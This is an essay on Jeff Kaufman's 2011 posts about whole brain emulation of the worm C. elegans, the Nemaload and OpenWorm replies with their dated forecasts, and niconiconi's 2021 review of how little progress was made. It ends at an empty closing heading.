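# Jeff Kaufman's 2011 posts on emulating C. elegans and niconiconi's ten-year check

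## Kaufman's two posts of 2011 and the inference they draw from the worm

On 29 October 2011 the blogger Jeff Kaufman posted a short survey, *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elgans* [sic] (2011), to LessWrong, a discussion forum whose users often write about the future of technology. Kaufman had looked for attempts to simulate the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long, and found none that had got very far. He concluded that running a human brain as software was probably hundreds of years away. Two commenters, David Dalrymple and Stephen Larson, replied that they were working on the worm themselves. On 2 November Kaufman published a revised version, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), on his own blog. Ten years later, on 1 October 2021, the LessWrong user niconiconi returned to the exchange in *Whole Brain Emulation: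 No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021).

### Emulation, wiring and weights

Whole brain emulation (WBE), informally called uploading, means running a copy of a particular brain's workings as software. In both posts Kaufman pointed readers to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a long study from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to scan a brain, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaved essentially like the original.

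Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. Suppose a brain in state *x*(*t*) at time *t* receives an input *I* and moves to its next state by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). Its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A program with its own rule *F* simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. Real brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no program could meet this standard exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer version, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

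Neurons, the cells that carry signals through a nervous system, connect in two main ways. A chemical synapse passes signals in one direction, and a gap junction is a direct electrical link that works in both. John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome, the map of these connections, in 1986. *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans with a Touch-response Circuit* (Suzuki, Tsuji and Ohtake, 2005) reports that it contains 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, about 600 gap junctions and about 2,000 connections between neurons and muscles.

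The map lacks the weights. A weight, as Kaufman uses the word, is a single number for how strongly one neuron affects another, positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it. In a simple model, a neuron multiplies the activity of each neuron that feeds it by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total is high enough. If a neuron has two active inputs with weights +2 and −3, the total is −1 and the neuron stays silent. Changing the −3 to +3 leaves the wiring diagram the same but raises the total to 5, so the neuron fires.

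Sandberg and Bostrom noted that neuroscientists had mapped the worm's wiring completely but still lacked detailed measurements of how its cells behave electrically, probably because its neurons are so small and hard to study. One milestone on their roadmap is a full inventory of a nervous system such as the worm's, including its connections and the electrical properties of its cells and synapses. Another is an emulation of *C. elegans*, or a similarly simple animal, from scanned data. They rank a model of the species in general as an earlier step, and say it would not be a true emulation because it copies no individual.

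They were nonetheless fairly optimistic. In 2008 they saw no obvious obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate, and they thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if models at the level of electrophysiology turned out to be detailed enough. This date rests mainly on trends in computing. They estimated that emulating a human brain at that level would take 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. A million dollars would buy that much computing power by 2033 if supercomputers kept improving at their recent pace, or by 2068 at the slower pace of ordinary computers.

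### Why Kaufman chose the worm

Kaufman used the same figure of 10<sup>22</sup>. The fastest supercomputer of 2011 ran at nearly 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so a human emulation needed a machine about a million times faster. That is roughly twenty doublings, or thirty years at eighteen months per doubling. He had trouble imagining that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would last so long. But most of his argument concerns how long it will take people to learn what such a computer should run.

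There was little progress to measure on the human brain itself. It has around a hundred billion neurons, and mapping their connections would take decades. Even the fruit fly, with around a hundred thousand neurons by Kaufman's count, was more than researchers could handle at the time. The worm had so few neurons that biologists had named every one, and they had studied it intensively for decades.

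The worm's wiring had been available since 1986, and Kaufman judged that computers had been powerful enough to simulate its 302 neurons for at least as long, so two of the usual excuses did not apply. If nobody had uploaded a worm after 25 years, something else must be hard, and the length of the delay gives a rough idea of how hard. Kaufman wrote that he had expected to find successful simulations, and that he significantly raised his estimate of the difficulty of whole brain emulation when he found none.

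### The three projects

Kaufman found a lot of work on parts of the worm but only three projects that had tried to put the parts together. The earliest was NemaSys, at the University of Oregon in the late 1990s. Its members planned to model the body, all the neurons and senses, and every connection among neurons and between neurons and muscles. They published several papers on chemotaxis, the worm's way of steering by chemical traces, but none on the simulation, and Kaufman could not tell whether they had received funding for it.

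The Perfect C. elegans Project began in 1998. Kaufman lists Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, Shugo Hamahashi of Keio University and Sean Luke of the University of Maryland as researchers on it. The abstract of *The perfect C. elegans project* (1998) gives their eventual aim as a complete synthetic model of the worm's cellular structure and function, covering its development as well as its behaviour, which is much more than a model of its nervous system. Kaufman found an initial report, with the simulation still incomplete, and nothing after it.

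The third project, the Virtual C. elegans at Hiroshima University around 2004, produced a working program. Its designers wanted a simulated worm that would respond to touch as a real one does, backing away from a touch near the head and moving forward after a touch near the tail. In the version that Suzuki and colleagues describe in detail, the body is a chain of stiff links with twelve joints. Two wave generators, one for forward movement and one for backward, send rhythmic signals towards the muscles. Six touch-sensing neurons feed a small circuit that suppresses one of the rhythms, so the worm moves in the direction of the other.

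Suzuki and colleagues took most of this circuit's wiring from the 1986 map, but they could not get the weights from it. They wrote that biologists had no way of measuring the weights in living worms, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method in which a program tries many sets of weights, keeps the ones that work best, and mixes and alters them to make the next generation. The algorithm set the weights of 47 chemical synapses and 9 gap junctions, aiming for the right response to a touch at the front, a touch at the back, and no touch.

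Kaufman had reason to call this step "kind of cheating". With 56 adjustable weights and only three targets, many different sets of weights would presumably have passed, and nothing identifies the set that a real worm uses. The program backs away from a poke because its designers searched until they found weights that made it do so. In the roadmap's terms, this is at best a simulation of one reflex. Suzuki and colleagues also had to guess at other parts of the model. They copied the connection pattern for some rear touch neurons from the front because biologists had never fully traced the rear connections, and they assumed the wave generators because the source of the worm's rhythm was unknown.

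Some evidence did support the Hiroshima work. In a companion model, *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans with Neural Oscillators* (2005), Suzuki, Goto and colleagues removed whole classes of neurons to imitate known mutant worms, and the simulated movement resembled that of the mutants. The resemblance was only qualitative, but this is a better test than the poke because it shows how the model behaves when the circuit is damaged. Researchers were still fitting weights by search a decade after Kaufman's posts. *A Neuromechanical Model of Multiple Network Rhythmic Pattern Generators for Forward Locomotion* (2021) again uses a genetic algorithm to set both the weights and their signs.

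By the time he wrote the blog post, Kaufman had also learned from Larson's comment about two newer models of the worm's body, from 2009 and 2010. Earlier simulations had used bodies so simple, with equal friction at every point, that a worm built that way could not have moved normally. The newer models improved the mechanics but did not supply the missing weights.

### The arithmetic

The LessWrong post itself contains no calculation behind "probably hundreds of years". One reader guessed that the phrase was shorthand for having no clear route to the goal. Kaufman had in fact worked out a number, and he explained it in the comments. It has four ingredients, all of them rough:

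- the years people had already spent on the worm;
- the further years they would need to finish it;
- the difficulty of the human brain compared with the worm's, which he guessed at 100 times as much discovery and innovation;
- a tenfold speed-up, because more people would join once early successes made the goal look practical.

In the comment, Kaufman counted 25 years of work since the connectome of 1986 and assumed another ten to finish, which gives (100/10) × (25 + 10) = 350 years. In the blog post he counted only 15 years so far, roughly the age of NemaSys, which gives 100 × (15 + 10) = 2,500 years, or 250 with the tenfold speed-up. He concedes in a footnote that the work might be as much as 25 years old, which would make the sped-up estimate 350 years again.

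The drop from 350 to 250 therefore reflects a different starting date, not new optimism. When a reader asked what he had learned from the comments, Kaufman replied that he now knew who was working on the worm, but that this had not changed his view of how difficult or distant either goal was.

He deliberately left out improvements in computer speed, storage and scanning, because these seemed to be moving along quickly without help from anyone interested in emulation. The factor of 100 covers only the discoveries that remain. It is also the least secure number in the calculation, and the result moves in direct proportion to it. With the tenfold speed-up unchanged, other guesses give:

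| Human brain compared with worm | If the worm takes 25 years | If the worm takes 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much discovery | 25 years | 35 years |
| 30 times | 75 years | 105 years |
| 100 times (Kaufman's guess) | 250 years | 350 years |
| 1,000 times | 2,500 years | 3,500 years |

In 2011, 89 years remained until 2100. On the blog post's figures, a human upload falls within the century if the human problem is less than about 36 times harder than the worm, and on the comment's figures if it is less than about 25 times harder. Someone who accepted the rest of the argument but thought the human problem only twenty times harder would reach the opposite conclusion. The estimate depends just as much on the assumed speed-up. If ten times the interest made research only five times faster, the 250 years would become 500.

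In his second post, Kaufman replaced "probably hundreds of years" with the more cautious statement that he did not think anyone would be uploading people in this century. This claim is weaker and easier to check, and either of his totals would more than support it. He added that intelligence amplification might speed up progress, a possibility a LessWrong commenter had noted he left out, and that progress might stop altogether if cheap fossil fuels ran out.

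Kaufman also turned the worm's ten years from an assumption into a forecast. In the comment he had supposed the figure for the sake of the calculation ("Say we'll solve it in another ten"). In the blog post he predicted that, with the people then working on the problem, there would probably be a nematode simulation in about ten years. So he was pessimistic about human brains and moderately hopeful about the worm, and his estimate for humans depended on the worm succeeding around 2021. He did not say what would count as a simulation, though his complaint about the Hiroshima weights suggests that he wanted the weights to come from a real animal.

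### What readers objected to

Several commenters disputed the factor of 100. One cited the Human Genome Project, which moved slowly for years and then finished quickly. The commenter argued that most of the work there lay in developing the right methods, so early slowness was a poor guide to the total. Kaufman answered that he meant a finished worm emulation would represent about one per cent of the work of developing methods. He had never meant that the human brain was only 100 times larger than the worm's, he said, since the gap in size is vastly greater. The commenter called his estimate an intuition without good evidence.

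Kaufman then listed what makes the worm easy to emulate. It is transparent, and thin enough for chemicals to reach all its neurons at once. Its inputs and outputs are few enough to describe fully, its neural structure stays fixed, and it does not learn very much. He admitted this was not strong evidence and said he would like a better estimate. The list makes it plausible that methods for worms would fail on people, but it does not support 100 over 20 or 1,000.

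Another reader suspected that the main difficulty lies inside individual neurons, in processes that affect firing and that nobody yet understands. This problem is much the same however many neurons there are. If it is the main one, a correct emulation of a worm would arrive only when emulations of larger brains were nearly possible, and Kaufman's factor would be far too high. If the main obstacle is complicated wiring, one would expect a long gap between worm and human. The survey could not settle this because nobody had finished even the worm. As another commenter remarked, it would be more worrying if a working worm emulation were followed by a decade without progress on something like a snail.

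Another complaint was that the estimate was too sensitive. One reader found it odd that the news "no worm yet, but maybe in ten years" should push human uploads back by several centuries. If Kaufman had done the same survey ten years later and found an uploaded worm, he would presumably have been much more optimistic. Kaufman conceded most of this point by attaching "very wide error bars" to his 350 years. The failure to upload a worm is still some evidence that the problem is hard, even if it can't tell us when the problem will be solved.

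The strength of Kaufman's inference depends on how hard anyone had tried to emulate the worm. He listed sixteen people at seven institutions who seemed to have worked on it. One commenter doubted that all of them belonged on the list, because the papers from Oregon and from a group in Rome appeared to treat the worm's brain as a black box and not use the connectome. Kaufman defended NemaSys, the Oregon project, which had planned to model each of the 302 neurons from anatomical and physiological data, but conceded that the objection might be right about Rome. Another reader thought that nobody was really trying to develop the necessary methods, partly because funders did not see them as science worth paying for. Twenty-five years of occasional effort by small groups is weaker evidence of difficulty than 25 years of sustained work would be, but Kaufman does not distinguish between the two in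 his calculation.

Some readers also questioned whether emulating 302 neurons means anything without a body. One argued that the nervous system is probably not the dominant system in so small an animal, and that even a perfect emulation of it might do nothing an observer could recognise. A mouse brain would be easier to judge, because it produces large patterns of activity that show up on a scanner with no body attached. Another reader replied that the worm has only about 100 muscle cells, which did not sound unreasonably hard to model, although someone else pointed out that the whole animal has about 1,000 cells. Sandberg and Bostrom had not expected the body to be a major bottleneck, and the Hiroshima worm had a crude body. The objection complicates the worm as a test case, but the missing weights remain the larger problem.

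Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist working on brain scanning, had a different reason to doubt that the worm was the place to start. In a reply to Kaufman, he passed on the view of David Hall, one of the chief scientists behind the worm's connectome data, that nobody should spend time simulating the worm from the existing data. Researchers did not even know whether many of the synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Hayworth thought that a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate despite its greater size. If so, the worm is a poor stand-in for the easiest one per cent of the problem. Larson disagreed, answering that no part of a mammal's brain was known in anything like the same detail.

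## The replies from Nemaload and OpenWorm, and the dates they gave

David Dalrymple also thought the existing data on the worm were not enough to emulate it, and he planned to collect the missing data himself. In 2011 he was working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a project he named Nemaload. When a reader of Kaufman's LessWrong post mentioned him, Dalrymple, who posts there as davidad, replied with a short argument for trying again where many had failed. Stephen Larson wrote in the same thread about OpenWorm, an open-source project that started from the data already available.

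### Dalrymple's case for measuring living worms

Dalrymple began with the connectome, which he considered not very helpful for emulating the worm. He compared it to a circuit schematic with every component symbol erased, leaving only the wires. An engineer could see that two points connect, but not whether a resistor, a capacitor or a transistor sits between them. People often think of the connectome as a complete schematic, from which an engineer could rebuild the device.

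*We Can Must and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, lists other missing data besides the weights: each cell's capacitance (how much electrical charge its membrane stores), the shapes of its branches, and the threshold at which it fires, which shifts as the animal learns.

Dalrymple wanted to measure how the whole system behaves. He planned to disturb individual neurons thousands of times, record how the network responded, and have a statistical model choose the next disturbance in a fast loop. Recording alone would leave cause and effect unclear, because when two neurons tend to be active together, either may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Switching on one neuron and seeing the other respond is much better evidence that the first affects the second.

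The statistical model would keep the number of experiments manageable. The 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs and about 4.5 million triples that an experimenter could stimulate together, and a neuron's response to two inputs at once may differ from the sum of its responses to each. Nobody could test every combination, but a program that updates after each result can pick the stimulus likely to be most informative. Thousands of recordings would also rule out far more wrong sets of weights than the Hiroshima group's three target behaviours could.

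### Controlling and recording neurons with light

Electrodes, the usual tools for such measurements, work poorly on the worm because its neurons are tiny and hard to reach. According to *Optical Silencing of C. elegans Cells with Arch Proton Pump* (2012), researchers had relied almost entirely on killing neurons with lasers, giving the worms drugs, or studying mutants. None of these methods lets an experimenter briefly switch a chosen neuron on or off.

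In optogenetics, researchers alter an animal's genes so that chosen cells make a light-sensitive protein, originally from a microbe or another simple organism. When light hits the protein, the protein lets charged particles through the cell's membrane or pumps them across it. Some of these proteins make a neuron fire, and others silence it.

The technique was advancing quickly when Dalrymple wrote. In January 2011, Scientific American's *Single Worm Neurons Remotely Controlled with Lasers* described a system that graduate student Andrew Leifer and his collaborators had built at Harvard. Their software found the target neurons in a swimming worm and aimed lasers at them 50 times a second, accurate to 30 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They could use it to stop the worm, make it lay eggs, or make it reverse as if it had bumped into something. Leifer hoped such work would lead to a computer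 model of the entire nervous system, which he likened to uploading a rudimentary mind.

In those demonstrations, the researchers mostly judged the light's effect by watching the worm. Dalrymple also needed to see what the other neurons did, which he could do with calcium imaging. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so researchers engineer the cell to make a protein that glows in the presence of calcium, and they film the glow through a microscope. Shipley, Clark and colleagues later combined the two techniques in one instrument, described in *Simultaneous optogenetic manipulation and calcium imaging in freely moving C. elegans* (2014). They used the protein Channelrhodopsin to stimulate neurons and another, GCaMP3, to record them as the worm crawled. Their instrument targeted selected groups of neurons, well short of reading and controlling all 302.

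Dalrymple said only that it was no longer outrageous to aim for that, not that anyone could do it in 2011. It helped that the worm is transparent, easy to alter genetically, and "essentially clonal", meaning that individuals are nearly identical genetically. An experimenter could therefore hope to combine data from many worms, although Asterisk notes that the same neuron can differ in size and electrical properties from one animal to another. A model built from pooled data might describe a typical worm without matching any real worm.

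The worm's cylindrical body also caused problems because it bends light like a lens. Its neurons lie at different depths, which makes it hard to keep them all in focus, and its nervous system has little symmetry to exploit. Dalrymple expected clever optics and computation to overcome all these difficulties.

Kaufman replied that if wiring was not enough, even an electron microscope scan of a human brain at a resolution of five nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) would not capture what an emulation needs. Dalrymple answered that such a scan holds far more information than a connectome, especially if researchers stain the tissue first. They might learn to infer the missing values from a cell's shape, or find a stain that reveals them. But nobody yet knew which values mattered, even in the worm, and he saw no good reason to think any existing imaging technology could produce a human upload.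 He remained confident that human uploads would exist in his lifetime.

His method could not be applied directly to people. According to Asterisk, current techniques can get light only about 750 microns into tissue, which is enough for a worm but not for a human brain. This supports Kaufman's suspicion that a complete worm emulation would leave most of the problem of emulating a human brain unsolved. Studying worms could still help if researchers learned from them how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

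### The forecasts and what they imply

Dalrymple called himself a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who expected human brain emulation by the 2020s, and admitted that this made him prone to "ridiculously near-future dates". He expected to finish the worm in two to three years, and said he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. A reader asked him to restate this in a form suitable for PredictionBook, a public website where users recorded dated forecasts. Dalrymple gave two:

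| A complete functional simulation of the *C. elegans* nervous system will exist on | Probability |
|---|---|
| 8 June 2014 | 76% |
| 1 January 2020 | 99.8% |

His figures imply that if he missed the first date, he would still have about a 99% chance of succeeding by the second. He gave himself a 24% chance of missing the first date and a 23.8% chance (0.998 − 0.76) of succeeding between the two dates, and 0.238/0.24 is about 99%.

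Even a constant chance of success each year would not justify so much confidence. The first date was about 2.6 years away, and the second came about 5.6 years after it, 2.14 times as long. At a constant yearly chance, the probability of missing the second date after missing the first would be 0.24<sup>2.14</sup>, or about 5%. Dalrymple's figures imply 0.8%. He would have needed to expect progress to speed up, but a missed deadline usually means the problem is harder than it looked.

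A reader objected to the jump from 76% to 99.8%. The reader suspected that many people on LessWrong would put the risk of some extreme disruption to civilisation before 2020 above 0.2%, and added that lesser events could also stop the work. Dalrymple responded by dividing the remaining 0.2% into about 0.04% for an event that disrupted neuroscience, science in general or civilisation, and about 0.16% for the worm being so hard that it took eight years. The second figure is about 1 in 600, for a problem that several groups had already failed to solve.

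The same reader suspected the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Dalrymple fully agreed, but said that knowing about the fallacy does not make it go away. The reader suggested subtracting 10 to 15 percentage points from technological predictions, perhaps less from those near certainty. Subtracting the full 10 to 15 points would have lowered Dalrymple's forecasts to roughly 61–66% and 85–90%.

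Another reader asked to bet against Dalrymple at his stated odds. At 99.8%, a fair bet would have required him to risk $499 to win $1. The thread contains no reply from him.

One commenter gave a 90% probability that there would be no whole brain emulation of the worm by 2015, because doctoral students usually start out wildly optimistic and graduate five or six years later with something far from their original goal. The commenter hoped to be wrong, noting that Dalrymple was the youngest person ever to begin a graduate programme at MIT. The commenter's way of forecasting was better than Dalrymple's because it drew on how similar projects tend to turn out, while Dalrymple relied mainly on his own plan.

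The reader who wanted to record the forecasts also asked how anyone would judge whether a simulation was "complete" or "functional", since a program might reproduce nearly everything a worm does but miss one pattern of activity. Dalrymple replied that writing an objective test could take months, as it does for organisations that run technology prizes. His own test was whether the result felt satisfying to him, and he saw little point in formalising a forecast that was probably a product of the planning fallacy anyway. He had therefore given a probability to three significant figures for an event he had not defined. An emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense would have to copy an individual worm, but the wording of his forecast does not require this.

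### The thesis plan of April 2012

By the following spring Dalrymple had moved to Harvard's doctoral programme in biophysics. He was still taking courses and training in laboratories, but he still planned to upload a worm for his thesis. On 13 April 2012, under the username davidad, he shared a recorded lecture on LessWrong in a post titled *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience*. He had given the lecture to a class taught by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who professed disdain for neuroscience, to show the students how neuroscience might be improving.

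In many of the comments, readers disputed Dalrymple's views on the dangers of AI, but several were enthusiastic about the project. When Dalrymple said that the simulation should run in real time on a laptop, one promised to buy it as a screen saver. Dalrymple thought that it might even run on an iPhone, or at worst need a few servers, and that simulating the worm's surroundings would take at least five times as much computing power as simulating its nervous system. Another reader pointed out that success would help set an upper limit on the computing power needed for human emulation. Dalrymple agreed that the results would let him estimate that limit to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

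He did not expect this to persuade sceptics. They could reply that he had not modelled learning, that he had started with a connectome, or that worm neurons do not produce the sharp electrical spikes found in other animals. The human brain is also much larger. By his figures, a single neuron in the human cortex can have 10,000 synapses, more than the worm's entire nervous system has.

The comments also raised a more concrete test of success than Dalrymple's own satisfaction. One reader asked how he would show the world that the upload worked. Another, citing the lecture, replied that a simulation should reproduce the worm's stereotyped behaviours, such as turning around in response to a particular stimulus. But the Hiroshima program had already passed a test of this kind. A stronger test would be to disable the same neurons in the simulation and in living worms and compare the results. The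 lecture mentioned disabling neurons, but the reader who cited it was unsure whether Dalrymple meant this as a test of the model.

### OpenWorm's plan

OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution. According to Asterisk, the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter on 1 January 2010 that he would simulate the worm's whole brain. Larson, then a neuroscience graduate student in San Diego, noticed the announcement, and by early 2011 they had assembled a team.

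In the comment that Kaufman quotes in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, Larson reported that OpenWorm had just published a structural model of all 302 neurons. The model used NeuroML, a standard file format for describing neuron models, which lets modellers divide a cell into compartments and calculate the electrical state of each. He said the team would next add the connections between the neurons, and then whatever it could find about their electrical properties.

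It also planned to connect the neurons to a simulated body. Andrey Palyanov, one of its members, had built a mechanical worm from rigid parts and was now working on a soft one. The body's movements would help the team check whether the neurons were behaving sensibly. This check has the same weakness as the Hiroshima poke test, since a simulated worm might crawl properly with the wrong weights.

The plan's main attraction was that the team could improve the model piece by piece. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes software made of separate modules, so researchers can change one part or add new data without rebuilding everything. Larson set out an order of work but gave no completion date in the passage Kaufman quotes, and the firm dates in the exchange came from Dalrymple.

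### Whether to start with the worm

Ken Hayworth challenged this plan by suggesting that researchers emulate a piece of mammalian brain first. He favoured the retina because neuroscientists already had quite good models of what it does, and could check an emulation built from its wiring against them. Kaufman asked whether a very detailed scan would be useless without some visible clue to whether each synapse excites or inhibits. Hayworth agreed, but said that scientists already knew such clues for the retina and would find them elsewhere once it became routine to combine large scans with recordings of living tissue.

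Larson replied that the worm was far better documented. Nobody had a connectome of the retina, and researchers still disagreed about its cell types, whereas every cell in the worm had a name. Calcium imaging was far cheaper in worms. Altering a mouse's genes took months, but a researcher could switch off a worm's gene by feeding it suitable RNA. A modeller also needs to control a system's inputs and measure its outputs, which Larson considered much harder in a mammal.

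He accepted that the signs of many synapses were unknown, but said a programmer could leave these "known unknowns" blank and fill them in later. He argued that building the framework first would expose the gaps and give a common purpose to experimenters, who were collecting data without a shared model in mind. Methods for reading the signs with glowing proteins already existed, he said, but government agencies had little interest in paying to use them on the worm.

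Larson had the stronger argument about the quality of the anatomical data, and good reasons for building the software early. But his reply did not really address Hayworth's point that an emulation of the retina could be tested against a known answer. OpenWorm's framework also could not supply the missing measurements. For those, the project would still need someone to stimulate and record living neurons on a large scale, as Dalrymple was proposing to do.

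## How niconiconi's 2021 post answers the posts of 2011

Ten years later, niconiconi looked for the measurements Dalrymple had planned and the working model Larson's team had begun, and found neither. The resulting post, *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, is a sequel to Kaufman's survey, *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elgans*, and its title follows his. The new title at first repeated Kaufman's misspelling of the worm's name, but niconiconi corrected it after a commenter pointed out the error in both titles. A reader had also flagged a typo in Kaufman's title in 2011, but "elgans" is still there.

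### From Kaufman's question back to his conclusion

The post opens with the hopes of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and quotes Kaufman's question of whether someone should have uploaded a worm by 2011. It then describes the three early projects, which niconiconi calls dead ends, and the replies from Larson and Dalrymple, which "made the future look promising again", followed by Dalrymple's two dated forecasts. niconiconi reports that Larson's and Dalrymple's projects appear to have made no significant progress, and that neither produced a working simulation that resembles the animal's behaviour. The original version ended by quoting Kaufman's 2011 conclusion at length, including "probably hundreds of years", and asking what had gone wrong.

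The evidence for the central finding was thin. For OpenWorm, niconiconi cited a 2015 CNN interview in which Larson said the project was 20 to 30 per cent of the way to where it needed to be, and added that it seemed to have been in "development hell" ever since. For Nemaload, niconiconi had looked for a breakthrough from before Dalrymple left the project in 2012 and found none. Asterisk did reach a similar verdict on both projects in 2025, though.

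The title also claims more than niconiconi had checked, which was two stalled projects rather than all research on the worm. One commenter replied that there had been very small amounts of progress, rather than none, and gave the example of a simulated worm that reversed when it bumped into a wall, even though its programmers had set the weights by a crude rule.

Another commenter complained that niconiconi had conflated simulating a typical worm with uploading a particular one. The distinction affects how to score the forecasts. Dalrymple had promised "a complete functional simulation" and Kaufman had predicted "a nematode simulation", but niconiconi concluded that nobody could yet "upload" a nematode. Kaufman had contributed to the confusion by switching between "simulation" and "upload" himself.

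### What the post missed in the 2011 sources

Four days after writing "probably hundreds of years", Kaufman replaced it with the softer claim about this century in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*. The revision was easy to find, since a note linking to it is directly below the passage that niconiconi quotes. Kaufman's arithmetic still gave 250 years, so the old phrase does not misrepresent his calculation.

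The quotation also takes on a different meaning in the 2021 post. When Kaufman wrote that none of the simulation projects had got very far, he meant the groups in his survey. He had not yet heard of OpenWorm and did not know that Dalrymple was working on the worm. Niconiconi quotes the sentence at the end of the post, after describing how both those efforts stalled, so it reads as a judgment on them.

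A more serious omission is Kaufman's own forecast of a worm simulation in about ten years, which came due in November 2021, a month after niconiconi's post appeared. Leaving it out makes Kaufman look like a sceptic who was right and Dalrymple like an optimist who was wrong, when both were too optimistic. Dalrymple's error was far worse, because he had given success by 2020 a probability of 99.8%, while Kaufman had written "probably" and "about".

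niconiconi's ending would have been stronger if it had included the forecast. In Kaufman's formula, each extra year spent on the worm adds ten years to the estimate for humans. If the worm still needed another ten years in 2021, his 250 years would become 350. niconiconi quoted the old conclusion unchanged, so the estimate didn't take the new decade of evidence into account.

In the post, niconiconi also mistakenly says that nobody recorded Dalrymple's forecasts on PredictionBook, and calls this disappointing. The LessWrong user gwern, who had asked for the forecasts, posted links to two PredictionBook entries for them, numbers 4123 and 4124, in the same 2011 thread. A later commenter noted that both had turned out wrong. The links are some way below the forecasts, after an exchange about the planning fallacy, which may be why niconiconi missed them. The mistake doesn't change the outcome,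 but it makes the participants of 2011 look more careless than they were.

Two smaller details in niconiconi's post are not in the Dalrymple comment it quotes. According to niconiconi, Dalrymple expected to have an automated device for gathering the data "in a year or two", but the comment gives no date for such a device. The post also attributes to him a contrast between OpenWorm's reliance on anatomical data from dead worms and the need for data from living ones. This fits his argument, but the comment does not mention OpenWorm. Both details may have come from somewhere else.

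### Kaufman's comments and the rocket objection

Kaufman joined the discussion under the new post in October 2021. He pointed to his softer claim about this century and admitted that the worm was "nowhere near on track". By his own account, his forecast for the worm had failed, but this gave him no reason to expect human uploads any sooner.

One commenter thought that the worm's slow progress was weak evidence about either problem, and compared it to landing rockets upright. Airliners had been landing automatically since 1964, so a rocket could surely have done something similar around then, but SpaceX did not land one until 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised in 1970 to do it by 1980 and failed, nobody should have concluded that the feat was centuries away.

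The commenter added that computing power was clearly not the obstacle. By a rough estimate, simulating the worm's neurons would take about three billion operations per second, and small commercial processors could already do 200 to 300 trillion. The commenter asked whether Dalrymple had ever built his device and, if not, whether a large team with a budget of millions had run into some unexpected difficulty or no such team had ever existed.

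Another commenter pointed out that an experimental rocket called the DC-X had already landed on its tail in 1993, on a budget of about $60 million. The correction shortens the delay in the analogy but supports its argument, since the landing came once somebody paid for a serious attempt.

Kaufman replied that he was using the worm to estimate when human emulation would arrive. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since a solvable problem stays unsolved if nobody works on it, and an estimate must therefore account for neglect as well as difficulty. But neglect can end as soon as a funder takes an interest, so anyone who predicts that emulation will take centuries needs a reason to think the neglect will last.

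The objection also applies to Kaufman's arithmetic, which counts idle years the same as years of work. If only five of the 15 years he counted in the blog post represented real effort, and his other assumptions stayed the same, his estimate would fall from 250 years to 150. That is still well past 2100, so this change alone would not overturn his claim about this century. But the estimate depends heavily on how much effort went into those 15 years, which neither he nor niconiconi had measured.

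### The three updates

In response to the rocket objection, niconiconi went back to the sources and soon replied that Dalrymple had not built the device and that funding was indeed a major factor. niconiconi also directed the commenter to a new section of the post.

This first update draws on Kaufman's *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), which niconiconi had missed, for the point that researchers could not read a living worm's weights or tell how they change as it learns, so they could at best model a generic worm. The update calls such a model "merely a boring artificial neural network". It also quotes Dalrymple's Quora answer that with a million dollars of initial funding he would not have had to cancel the project when he did. The update concludes that the necessary recording technologies had not been developed and that the money to develop them was lacking.

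This diagnosis differs from the one in the first version, where niconiconi asked about the "unsolvable difficulties", as if ten years of failure had shown that there were some. Somebody might still supply the missing instrument and budget. But the pessimistic ending remains in the post, above the update that undercuts it.

In the second update, niconiconi reported that Dalrymple had given an "in-depth talk" on the project at a 2020 workshop for computer scientists. The workshop was run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The source was a participant's short account, which described a speaker who had tried and failed to model the worm's brain. As the participant understood it, technical constraints had stopped the work, and the necessary technology now seemed possible in theory, but nobody was interested enough to develop it.

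Dalrymple confirmed in a comment that he was the speaker and corrected the participant's impression that he was glad nobody had built such a model. He wrote that he wished more neuroscientists were trying to understand the worm's whole nervous system down to single cells, but that he now preferred to work on problems closer to AI safety. The participant's account supports the first update's diagnosis, but it is second-hand and qualified with "if I understood correctly".

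The third update, which now ends the "No Progress" post, is a note to future readers. niconiconi added it after people with direct knowledge of the field had commented in the first week. It links to Dalrymple's explanation of why so few people had worked on the problem, and to a list of recent research that showed the situation improving. It also links to a commenter's account of newer simulations and of what had happened at OpenWorm, and to a four-hour recording of a June 2021 workshop with Larson. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes whole brain emulation, organised the workshop.

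The post also changed higher up. At first niconiconi kept quotations short, thinking of the post as little more than a summary of Kaufman's. When readers asked what technology could measure the weights, niconiconi realised that people need context when someone restarts a forgotten discussion, and added Dalrymple's full comment on optogenetics.

### Reception and niconiconi's later account

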